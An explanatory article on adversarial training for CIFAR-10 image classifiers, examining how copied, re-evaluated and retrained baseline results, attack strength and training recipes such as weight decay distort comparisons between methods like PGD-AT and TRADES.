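# Comparing adversarial-training methods when some results are reproduced and others are copied

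## How adversarial training works and how its results are measured

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. An image classifier that correctly labels nearly every picture in a test set will usually mislabel the same pictures after someone makes small, well-chosen changes to their pixels. Adversarial training includes such altered pictures in training so that the model learns to label them correctly too. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants since 2017, and a paper that introduces one nearly always ranks it against older ones in a table. Some rows usually come from models that the authors trained themselves, and others repeat figures from earlier publications. To judge such a ranking, a reader has to know what the numbers measure and how many choices went into producing them.

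### Adversarial examples and the threat model

Take a classifier $f$ that gives an image $x$ one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, and suppose it labels $x$ correctly as $y$. An adversarial example is a nearby image $x'$ that gets a different label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this as three conditions:

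$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y, \qquad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

The third condition keeps $x'$ a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Together with the second condition, it defines the threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make. Most work measures the distance $d$ by the largest change to any single pixel value, called the $\ell_\infty$ distance. With the usual ε = 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower every pixel value at once, each by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that ε is kept small so that the true label stays the same, and an image of a frog still shows a frog after the attack. The paper also assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model, including its weights.

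This budget is more than enough to fool a network that has no defence. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy on unperturbed test images and 0.0% under attack.

### One step of PGD-AT

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss $L$, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss anywhere in the allowed set $S$ around it:

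$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model against that attack. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner one with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, is used here to increase the loss. The resulting method, PGD-AT, is the baseline in most comparisons. With their settings for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, one training step runs as follows.

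1. Random start. Take a batch of training images and shift every pixel value by a random amount between −8 and +8.
2. Gradient step. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keep only its sign, and move each pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Projection. Pull any value that now lies more than 8 from the original back to the limit. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
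4. Weight update. Pair the perturbed images with their original labels and take one ordinary training step on them.

Steps 2 and 3 together are written as $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$, where α is the step size and Π is the projection. One random start per batch is enough because each image gets a new one the next time it is used in training.

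Step 4 does not obviously improve the min-max objective, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at an inner maximum gives a valid direction for lowering the outer objective. The theorem requires a smooth function and an exact maximum. Real networks meet neither condition, so the argument ultimately depends on their observation that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

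Step 2 accounts for the extra computation. Seven attack steps and one weight update take about eight passes through the network, while ordinary training takes one. A faster option is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single attack step of full size ε. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) timed both in one codebase. Training took about 2,000 seconds with FGSM examples and 6,950 with PGD-AT, but the FGSM-trained model was about seven points less accurate under strong attack (37.28% against 44.33%).

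### TRADES and its coefficient

PGD-AT in this form trains only on perturbed images. The best-known alternative separates the two aims. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the observation that a classifier can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. Either it mislabels the image even without an attack, or it labels the image correctly but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary. The robust error is the sum of these two errors, and their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each:

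$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L(f(x), y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the model's output on the clean image and its output on the perturbed one, and the label does not enter into it. (Since that difference is zero at $x$ itself, where the gradient vanishes as well, the inner search has to begin from a tiny random displacement.)

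The coefficient 1/λ sets how much clean accuracy the training gives up for stability. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with points spread evenly along a line, where the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that follows the flips makes no mistakes on clean points, but an attacker can push every point across a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but an attacker can't cause any more errors. The TRADES solution tends to the first classifier as λ grows and to the second as λ shrinks.

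The same trade-off appears on real images. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 for a small network on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.31% to 81.72%, while accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%. On the larger network that most later papers cite, raising 1/λ from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under attack from 49.14% to 56.61%. A table row labelled "TRADES" therefore shows the trade-off at only one chosen value of 1/λ.

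### Why every attack gives an upper bound

The standard way to report a result is as a pair of numbers, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation in the threat model. Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass over the test set, but computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks.

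What people report instead is accuracy under some particular attack. If the attack turns up an adversarial example for an image, the model is certainly not robust there. If the attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist that the search missed. Counting the surviving images therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the weaker the attack, the higher the bound. (Certification methods prove lower bounds, but these often fall so far below the truth that RobustBench leaves them out.)

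In Mądry and colleagues' 2017 results on CIFAR-10, the same network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Its accuracy was about 10 points lower under the strongest attack than under the weakest. Pan and Yao's 2026 rerun of PGD-AT, which used a smaller network and averaged three training runs, also shows accuracy falling as the attack gets stronger. Accuracy was 85.35% on clean images, 48.35%, 46.74% and 46.31% under 10, 20 and 50 steps of PGD, and 44.33% under AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks that is now the common standard.

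### PGD-k and AutoAttack

PGD-k is the attack from the training loop above, run for k steps against a finished model. The name does not specify the step size or the number of restarts. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-20 moves each pixel value by 2/255 (about 0.008) per step, while Zhang and colleagues' PGD-20 moves it by 0.003. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses only 10 steps but restarts the attack five times from different random points. A larger k also does not guarantee a stronger attack. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations, and in Pan and Yao's figures, going from PGD-20 to PGD-50 lowers the score by 0.43 points, while switching from PGD-50 to AutoAttack lowers it by another 1.98.

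Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take these settings out of authors' hands. It has four parts.

The first is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found. Here it maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, for 100 iterations.

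Cross-entropy has a weakness as an attack objective. When a model assigns its chosen class a probability very close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and the attack has nowhere to go. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant produces exactly this condition without changing a single decision, so a model can look robust merely because its scores are large. The second part of AutoAttack therefore runs Auto-PGD on a different objective, the difference of logits ratio:

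$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \ne y} s_j \; - \; s_y}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the model's raw score for class $j$, $s_y$ is its score for the correct class, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. A constant factor in the scores cancels between numerator and denominator. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class. It tries nine wrong classes in turn, which is all of them on CIFAR-10.

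The third part, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again towards nine target classes with 100 iterations each. The fourth, Square Attack, tries changes and observes the model's outputs, up to 5,000 times per image. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed against models on which gradients are useless.

The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. When Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 published models, the robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and lower by more than ten points for 13 models. Some defences defeat AutoAttack without being robust, so its figure is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy, though usually a much tighter one than PGD gives. Pang and colleagues' default PGD-AT network scores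 56.60% under their PGD-10 and 52.19% under AutoAttack.

### Networks, checkpoints and CIFAR-10

Tables usually name the network next to its accuracies. Most entries on CIFAR-10 are wide residual networks. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) labels them WRN-d-w, where d is the number of convolutional layers and w is how many times wider each layer is than in the original residual network. The number of parameters grows in proportion to depth but with the square of the width. WRN-40-2 has 2.2 million parameters, WRN-40-4 has 8.9 million, and WRN-28-10, though shallower, has 36.5 million. Mądry and colleagues used a network ten times wider than the original, and WRN-34-10 became the usual size for comparisons, with the much smaller ResNet-18 as the option that needs less compute.

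The model under attack is a checkpoint, the network's weights saved at one moment in training, so the network's name alone does not identify it. Training passes over the data a hundred times or more, and authors report results for one checkpoint. Pang and colleagues choose the one with the best PGD-10 accuracy. Pan and Yao do the same but measure that accuracy on 1,000 images they held back from training.

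The images nearly always come from CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky, one of its creators, describes it as 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, exactly 1,000 test images per class. Because the pictures are so small, a method that needs eight or more passes per batch remains practical. CIFAR-10 also left more room for progress than MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack on MNIST, against 45.8% on CIFAR-10. Later papers kept their dataset and their ε, and the more papers did so, the more others followed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with 38 for the harder CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs. With 10,000 test images,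 each image changes the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which is why tables print two decimals.

### A three-row table

The following rows come from the RobustBench leaderboard. The first two are the original PGD-AT and TRADES models, and the third is from *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice et al., 2020).

| Entry | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
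|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | WRN-34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Rice and colleagues | WRN-34-20 | 85.34 | 53.42 |

The table appears to show two improvements. TRADES is 2.2 points less accurate than PGD-AT on clean images but nine points more robust, which means it classifies about 900 more test images correctly under all four attacks. The third entry beats TRADES on both measures. A reader choosing a method from these results would pick the third entry, keep TRADES as a close second and drop PGD-AT.

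The third entry is also PGD-AT. Rice and colleagues used the same method as the first row, but they stopped training early and used a network twice as wide. PGD-AT ranks both first and last in the table, and the 9.38-point gap between those two results is slightly larger than the gap that seemed to show TRADES was better.

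## Where the numbers in a comparison table come from

PGD-AT can rank both first and last in one table because each row reports the accuracy of one trained network under one attack, and that accuracy depends only partly on the training method. To interpret a row, a reader needs to know who trained the network and who attacked it.

### Four ways to fill a row

Copying a number from an earlier paper or a leaderboard takes the least work. It involves no new runs, so the network, its training and the attack are the ones used in the earlier work.

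If a method's original weights have been released, researchers can download them and run their own attack to get a re-evaluated number. They don't retrain the networks, but they test every network they re-evaluate with the same attack.

Researchers can also retrain the method with its original code. The new weights come from a new random starting point, while the optimiser, schedule and other settings stay close to the original ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports such baselines for seven "plug-in" defences, which can be combined with different training methods, using their official implementations and recommended hyperparameters. In *Generalist++* (2025), Wang, Mo and colleagues also trained every baseline from scratch with its public code.

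The last option is to reimplement the old method in the new paper's code and train it with the same settings as the new method. This gives the closest match in training conditions between rows. However, the reimplementation may contain mistakes, or settings chosen for the new method may suit the old one badly.

In practice, these categories overlap. Pang and colleagues retrained PGD-AT and TRADES using released code but changed its settings. The 44.04% that RobustBench lists for the original PGD-AT model is a re-evaluated result, but it becomes a copied one when a paper reprints it.

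The four figures below show how much the choice of source matters for TRADES. All use a WRN-34-10 with ε = 0.031, the perturbation budget in the original TRADES code, which is slightly smaller than 8/255.

| How the number arose | Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the 2019 paper | PGD-20 | 56.61 |
| Re-evaluated from the released weights | AutoAttack | 53.08 |
| Retrained in 2020, close to the original settings | AutoAttack | 51.85 |
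| Retrained in 2020 with a different weight decay, mean of five runs | AutoAttack | 54.28 |

The first two figures were measured on the same weights, so the 3.53-point difference between them comes entirely from the attack. Pang and colleagues produced the retrained figures. The first of these is 1.23 points below the released model's, even though the settings were nearly the same, so retraining doesn't always help a baseline. A new method that scored 54% under AutoAttack would beat TRADES in two of these rows and lose to it in the other two.

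### What the gap between two rows contains

Call the gap in robust accuracy between two rows Δ. As a first approximation it is a sum:

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{method}} + \Delta_{\text{recipe}} + \Delta_{\text{architecture}} + \Delta_{\text{data}} + \Delta_{\text{evaluation}} + \Delta_{\text{chance}}$$

The evaluation term covers the attack, the value of ε and the choice of test images. The chance term covers the random initial weights, the order of the training images and any randomness in the attack. Readers want the method term, which they can read off the table only if the other terms are small.

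A term cancels when both rows share a setting. In the next table, we assume that authors use one attack, one network and one training set for everything they run themselves, and one recipe for everything they train in their own code. A paper's new method counts as a row trained in that paper's code.

| Pair of rows | Terms that cancel | Terms that remain besides the method |
|---|---|---|
| Copied, with a row of any type | None automatically | Recipe, architecture, data, evaluation, chance |
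| Re-evaluated, with re-evaluated | Evaluation | Recipe, architecture, data, chance |
| Re-evaluated, with either kind of retraining | Evaluation; also architecture and data if the retraining matches the released model | Recipe, chance |
| Retrained with original code, with the same | Evaluation, architecture, data | Recipe, chance |
| Retrained with original code, with trained in the new paper's code | Evaluation, architecture, data | Recipe, chance |
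| Both trained in the new paper's code | Evaluation, architecture, data, recipe | Chance |

Random variation between training runs never cancels out when two methods are compared, although averaging over several runs reduces it. Copied results are sometimes more comparable than the table suggests. For example, two figures copied from the same leaderboard were produced by the same evaluation, so they can be compared as if both models had been re-evaluated together.

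The sum is only approximate because the terms interact. Pang and colleagues trained PGD-AT and TRADES on the same architecture with two values of weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small. Under AutoAttack, TRADES led PGD-AT by 2.22 points with the older value (50.94% against 48.72%) and by 1.64 points with the newer one (53.83% against 52.19%). So even when two rows share a recipe, the gap between them is the method's advantage under that recipe, and it could differ under another.

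### PGD-AT at 44.04% and at 52.19%

Suppose a new method reaches 53.0% under AutoAttack with a WRN-34-10. Its paper compares it with the original PGD-AT model, which RobustBench lists at 44.04% with the same architecture. The new method's lead is 8.96 points, so it correctly classifies almost 900 more of the 10,000 test images under attack.

Pang and colleagues retrained PGD-AT on a WRN-34-10 in 2020 and reached 52.19%. The new method scores 0.81 points higher than that baseline, a difference of 81 images.

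The two PGD-AT rows use the same method, architecture and training data, and both were evaluated with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The 8.15-point difference between them must therefore come from the training recipe and chance, and mostly from the recipe, because the retraining used a different weight decay and an earlier checkpoint. So training PGD-AT well gives about 91% of the 8.96-point gain without the new method. The remaining 0.81 points are a better estimate of what the new method adds, but they may still reflect some differences in recipe and chance.

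Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. When Pang and colleagues added it, their PGD-AT model reached exactly 53.00%, so the "new method" in this example could be PGD-AT with one common training trick.

### Errors in both directions

A copied or re-evaluated result reflects the training settings of the year the method came out, so it tends to understate the method's performance. Pang and colleagues warn that this applies to released code as well as released weights, because an effective improvement can look weak if its developers happened to use poor settings.

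Copied results from older attacks err in the other direction, overstating robustness. The 2020 defence k-Winners-Take-All, which passes on only the largest activations in each layer, had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. Croce and colleagues measured 18.50% with AutoAttack, and then 7.40% after giving its Square Attack component 30 restarts. A table that copied the published figure would make this defence look about as robust as a well-trained PGD-AT model.

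Retraining the baseline avoids relying on a number measured under an older attack, but the result depends on how much effort researchers put into a method they hope to beat. Wang and colleagues report 46.11% under AutoAttack for PGD-AT on a WRN-32-10. Their own method trains separate copies of the network for separate goals and averages their weights. The version that targets both clean accuracy and robustness reaches 52.91%, a lead of 6.80 points. The lead would be only 0.72 points over the 2020 PGD-AT model, which reaches 52.19% on a network just two layers deeper. Their model also has a clean accuracy of 91.03%, compared with 86.07% for the 2020 model. The method may well improve the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but its robustness gain looks much larger in the table than it would against a stronger baseline.

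The same table includes TRADES with its coefficient set to 1, the value in the usual range that most favours clean accuracy. On a ResNet-18 it scores 40.32% under AutoAttack. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, got 48.8% from TRADES on a close variant of that network. Wang and colleagues print the coefficient in the row label, and the setting is reasonable for comparing clean accuracy. But they also cite the 40.32% as evidence that their method is substantially more robust, and TRADES with this setting is a weak baseline for robustness.

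Sometimes a reproduced baseline looks wrong from the table alone. In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) trained two networks of equal depth with PGD-AT. The narrow WRN-28-4 scored 48.96%, while the WRN-28-10, with about six times as many parameters, scored 44.56%. Both are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.38 and 1.14 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. TRADES improved with width in the same table, from 46.99% to 48.16%. The recipe probably didn't suit PGD-AT on the wider network, so comparing another method with that row overstates the method's advantage by four points or more.

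A careful reproduction can also fail to match published results. Kanai and colleagues report in a footnote that they could not reproduce the published results of two methods, although they had not modified the code. One was adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. They suggest the difference may arise because they report averages over several runs. A released model comes from a single run, which its developers may have picked from several.

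In Kanai and colleagues' runs, TRADES with AWP averaged 55.6% on a WRN-34-10, and their own loss function with AWP averaged 56.03%. RobustBench lists the released AWP model with that architecture at 56.17%. The gap between the two baseline figures is small, but it changes the ranking, because the new loss beats the reproduced baseline by about 0.4 points and trails the RobustBench figure by 0.14. Only their variant that also includes TRADES, at 56.4%, beats both.

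### How RobustBench fills its rows

RobustBench tries to eliminate differences caused by how models are evaluated. Croce and colleagues ask submitters for a public paper describing the method, the trained weights (which can be shared privately), and a model that meets three restrictions. They then run AutoAttack themselves. They temporarily accept a model without weights if its authors have run AutoAttack, but they mark the entry "unverified" and may remove it later.

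The restrictions rule out models on which standard attacks often fail for the wrong reasons:

- Models whose gradients with respect to the input are zero, for example because they round the pixel values first. A gradient attack has nothing to follow.
- Models with randomness in the forward pass. The gradient changes from one pass to the next, and so can the predicted label, which means that even the definition of robust accuracy has to change.
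- Models that run an optimisation loop for every prediction. Computing gradients through the loop is very expensive or impossible.

Croce and colleagues concede that excluding these defences may bias the leaderboard, since some of them could be robust. They preferred a reliable evaluation of fewer models and said they would lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test for the others appeared. They also added an automatic warning to AutoAttack. If Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, the leaderboard flags the result as potentially unreliable. For many older entries, including the original PGD-AT and TRADES models, the leaderboard lists this flag as "Unknown".

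Models are not retrained for the leaderboard. Their results are either re-evaluated or, for unverified entries, supplied by the authors, so every gap between entries still includes the effects of recipe, architecture, data and chance. The leaderboard ranks trained models, and a reader who wants to rank methods has to allow for these differences using the notes under each title. Some differences are easy to miss. Seven entries, including TRADES, are noted as using ε = 0.031. The top entry, at 73.71%, has a cross in the "extra data" column, but according to the note under its title, it was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

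A model's rank can also depend on a figure other than AutoAttack's. RobustBench invites other researchers to submit stronger attacks, and it lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model as the "best known" robust accuracy. For twelve entries on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard, this value comes from the original authors' own evaluation. One model, for example, has 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% in the "best known" column, with a note that the authors combined AutoAttack with another attack.

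An outside value enters the column only if it is lower than the value it replaces, so authors can't use one to improve their score. In eleven of the twelve entries the difference is at most 0.13 points, and in the other it is 0.37. Still, the column doesn't compare models on equal terms, because some have been tested against more attacks than others. This can affect even the top of the ranking. The MeanSparse model has the highest AutoAttack accuracy on the leaderboard, 75.28%, but it ranks second because a further attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

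### A randomised network at 82.6%

Other listings have no such rules. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* has five rows. Its highest AutoAttack figure, 82.6%, is almost nine points above that of the best model on RobustBench and belongs to a randomised WRN-34-10 with 92.26% clean accuracy. The listing gives each paper's title but not who ran the attack, which version they used, or whether the models used extra data.

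The 82.60% figure matches its source, *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (2021), where Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis report it after running all four AutoAttack components. Their network divides the units of each layer into small blocks. In each block, it selects one unit at random, with higher probability for units that respond more strongly, and sets the others to zero. The same image can therefore take a different path through the network each time.

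An attacker who computes a gradient on one path learns little about the path the network will take next. Panousis and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a second test in which the attack averages the gradient over 20 passes (expectation over transformation). Under Auto-PGD, accuracy was 82.55% with the cross-entropy loss and 79.00% with the DLR loss. They call the decrease negligible, but the averaged DLR attack alone lowers accuracy further than the whole standard ensemble does, so the listing shows a figure 3.6 points above the lowest one in the paper.

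The true value could be much lower than 79%. Croce and colleagues warn that averaging gradients is often effective but may not be sufficient for randomised models, which need attacks designed for them. In the same paper, the version of the network with a width of only 1 scores 74.71% under AutoAttack, more than the best RobustBench model, a WRN-94-16 trained on 300 million extra images. A failed attack is a more plausible explanation than random selection making up for the difference in capacity and data. RobustBench would exclude the network because of its randomness, and its 82.6% doesn't belong in a column with deterministic models until someone attacks it properly.

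### What published tables mark and omit

Panousis and colleagues present the 82.60% in a mixed table. Eleven rows come from the AutoAttack leaderboard, the predecessor of RobustBench, and three are their own networks. A dagger marks models trained with additional unlabelled data. The caption gives the leaderboard as the source of the results, which, read literally, includes their own three rows. The table gives the architecture of their networks but not of the copied ones. It omits clean accuracies and doesn't note the smaller ε for TRADES. Most importantly, it doesn't indicate that the eleven copied models are deterministic and the other three are random. Panousis and colleagues claim an improvement of 16.72 points over the best copied row, but the evaluation term could account for all of it.

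Panousis and colleagues handled copied results better in a separate comparison under PGD-20. They took the PGD-AT baselines from another paper, but used the same WRN-34 networks and similar training settings for their own models. The comparison is therefore unaffected by differences in architecture and only slightly affected by differences in training settings.

Pang and colleagues disclose more in the table where they compare retrained TRADES models with leaderboard entries. They state in the caption that the other results come from the AutoAttack leaderboard, and in the text that these results are based on released models. The table has separate blocks for ε = 8/255 and ε = 0.031. Their two WRN-34-10 rows give a mean and standard deviation over five runs, which the copied rows lack. The table omits the recipes behind the copied rows, though another table in the paper lists many of them.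 In the ε = 0.031 block, TRADES appears twice, at 54.28% retrained and 53.08% copied. Another method in that block is listed at 53.34%, so it ranks above or below TRADES depending on which TRADES row the reader uses.

Newer papers haven't settled on a common way to mark which results are copied and which are reproduced. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares a defence that cleans images before classification with the leading methods "as listed" on RobustBench. From that phrase alone, readers can tell where the competing methods come from, but not whether their figures were copied or obtained by attacking the listed models again.

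In the November 2026 table by Ye and colleagues, superscripts separate deterministic from randomised models and mark extra training data, which Panousis and colleagues' table only partly does. No symbol shows who produced each row, though the text identifies one competing defence as a reproduction and adds that it used a million synthetic images. The column headed "AA" combines results from two different tests. Ye and colleagues tested deterministic models using Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and a targeted version of Auto-PGD, and randomised models using cross-entropy and the untargeted DLR loss, with averaged gradients. Neither test is the full AutoAttack ensemble, and both use 9,000 test images instead of 10,000. The paper explains the attacks and the test split, but a later author who copies only the column will lose that information. In that column, Ye and colleagues' randomised model scores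 76.11% and the TRADES model on the same architecture scores 46.99%.

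## Training recipe and choice of checkpoint

The two PGD-AT networks score 44.04% and 52.19% under AutoAttack, and most of that gap comes from the training recipe. Few parts of a recipe appear in results tables. In 2020, Pang and colleagues measured the effect of each part.

### Twenty-one methods, nineteen recipes

They started from a puzzling result in Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, which reported that plain PGD-AT matches TRADES and most other improvements if training stops early enough. But the TRADES code already stopped early, at epoch 76 (an epoch is one pass over the training images), one epoch after cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Rice and colleagues' PGD-AT also beat the original PGD-AT even without early stopping, so something else had to differ.

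Pang and colleagues compared the two codebases. Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which keeps the weights smaller than the 2 × 10⁻⁴ used for TRADES. They also drew the random starting perturbation from a uniform instead of a Gaussian distribution, and ran the batch-normalisation layers in a different mode. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, small differences like these changed robust accuracy by about five points.

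They then collected the settings of 21 published methods, partly from the papers and partly from the released code. Initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, batch sizes from 32 to 256 images, and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. Nine methods used the weight decay of the original PGD-AT code, 2 × 10⁻⁴, while eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴ and four used 1 × 10⁻⁴. Only TRADES and the method of Rice and colleagues stopped training early. Counting every setting in the survey, the 21 methods used 19 different recipes, and the only three that shared one were the original PGD-AT and two later methods that kept its settings.

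### One change at a time

For their own experiments, Pang and colleagues fixed the dataset (CIFAR-10), the budget (ε = 8/255) and a default recipe close to that of Rice and colleagues. It trains PGD-AT for 110 epochs in batches of 128 images, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.1 that drops tenfold at epochs 100 and 105. They changed one setting at a time. These are the main results for WRN-34-10:

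| Change from the default | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| Weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| Weight decay 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| Batch size 512, same learning rate | 86.29 | 50.17 | – |
| Batch size 512, learning rate × 4 | 86.47 | 55.49 | – |
| Adam optimiser | 81.00 | 52.54 | 46.52 |
| Label smoothing 0.2 | 86.09 | 57.31 | 53.00 |
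| Batch normalisation in eval mode | 87.38 | 56.04 | 51.93 |
| Softplus activation | 86.60 | 56.44 | 52.70 |
| Fewer attack steps early in training | 88.81 | 56.41 | 49.81 |

Weight decay matters most among the settings that differ across published methods. Raising it from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ lifts PGD-10 accuracy from 49.45% to 56.60% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19%. The abstract's "more than 7%" therefore refers to the PGD gain of 7.15 points. The AutoAttack gain is 5.76 points, which is more than many papers claim for a new method. Clean accuracy changes by only 0.20 points.

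Batch size affects robust accuracy mostly through the learning rate. With the number of epochs fixed, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 cuts the number of weight updates to a quarter and lowers PGD-10 accuracy by 6.43 points. Multiplying the learning rate by four as well recovers 5.32 of those points.

Replacing the default optimiser with Adam lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.67 points, and replacing it with AdamW lowers accuracy by 6.40. Pang and colleagues report both results at a single initial learning rate, 0.0001, so part of the drop may be due to the learning rate rather than the optimisers. Accuracy with three other variants of gradient descent is within about half a point of the default.

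Label smoothing adds 0.5 to 0.8 points under AutoAttack on this network. Its benefit looks larger under PGD-10, a weaker attack. Raising the smoothing from 0.2 to 0.4 increases PGD-10 accuracy from 57.31% to 57.63% but lowers AutoAttack accuracy from 53.00% to 52.71%. Pang and colleagues warn that label smoothing can cause gradient masking and advise careful evaluation of any defence that uses it.

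Stopping attacks early during training shows the same problem more clearly. The training loop ends each attack soon after the network misclassifies the image, and allows more steps as training goes on. This raises clean accuracy by 2.74 points and lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 2.38 points. PGD-10 accuracy hardly changes, so an evaluation using only PGD-10 would miss the loss of robustness. By contrast, gradually raising the learning rate or ε over the first 10 to 20 epochs makes almost no difference on any measure.

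Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread. In train mode it takes these statistics from the current batch, and in eval mode it uses running averages stored earlier. Pang and colleagues varied the mode only while generating the training attacks. On six architectures, eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.89 to 1.91 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points. They prefer eval mode because in train mode every intermediate attack step also updates the stored averages, which the network uses at test time.

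Batch normalisation can matter far more when training mixes clean and perturbed images. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on such a mix. With one set of normalisation layers for both kinds of image, it scored 49.75% under PGD-10 but only 7.03% under AutoAttack. With separate layers for each kind, it scored 51.33% and 46.19%. The choice of layers would have seemed minor if the model had been tested only with PGD-10.

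The activation function is the non-linear step between layers. Replacing the usual ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with the smooth Softplus raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.51 points on WRN-34-10. For TRADES on the smaller ResNet-18, the gain was 1.39 points. Pang and colleagues conclude that smoothness helps low-capacity networks most. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, found a gain of 0.8 points for another smooth function, SiLU, but no consistent benefit from smoothness.

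The settings also interact. Softplus alone adds 0.51 points and label smoothing of 0.1 alone adds 0.55, but together they add 0.82. Four of the activation functions did so badly with the default weight decay that Pang and colleagues lowered it tenfold for them. Most of these experiments give one figure per setting without a spread, so differences of two or three tenths of a point could be due to chance.

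Pang and colleagues recommend a baseline for CIFAR-10 that uses batches of 128, gradient descent with momentum, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and eval mode. Mild label smoothing and a smooth activation are optional. Later papers have adopted much of this baseline. For instance, the 2024 batch-normalisation study uses their number of epochs, learning-rate schedule and weight decay.

### Why weight decay affects robust accuracy more

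An attack can still succeed on a correctly classified image if the image lies too close to the decision boundary. A training setting that moves the boundary farther from images while keeping them on the same side will therefore raise robust accuracy without changing clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues plotted slices through the decision boundary near test images and found wider margins in the networks trained with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

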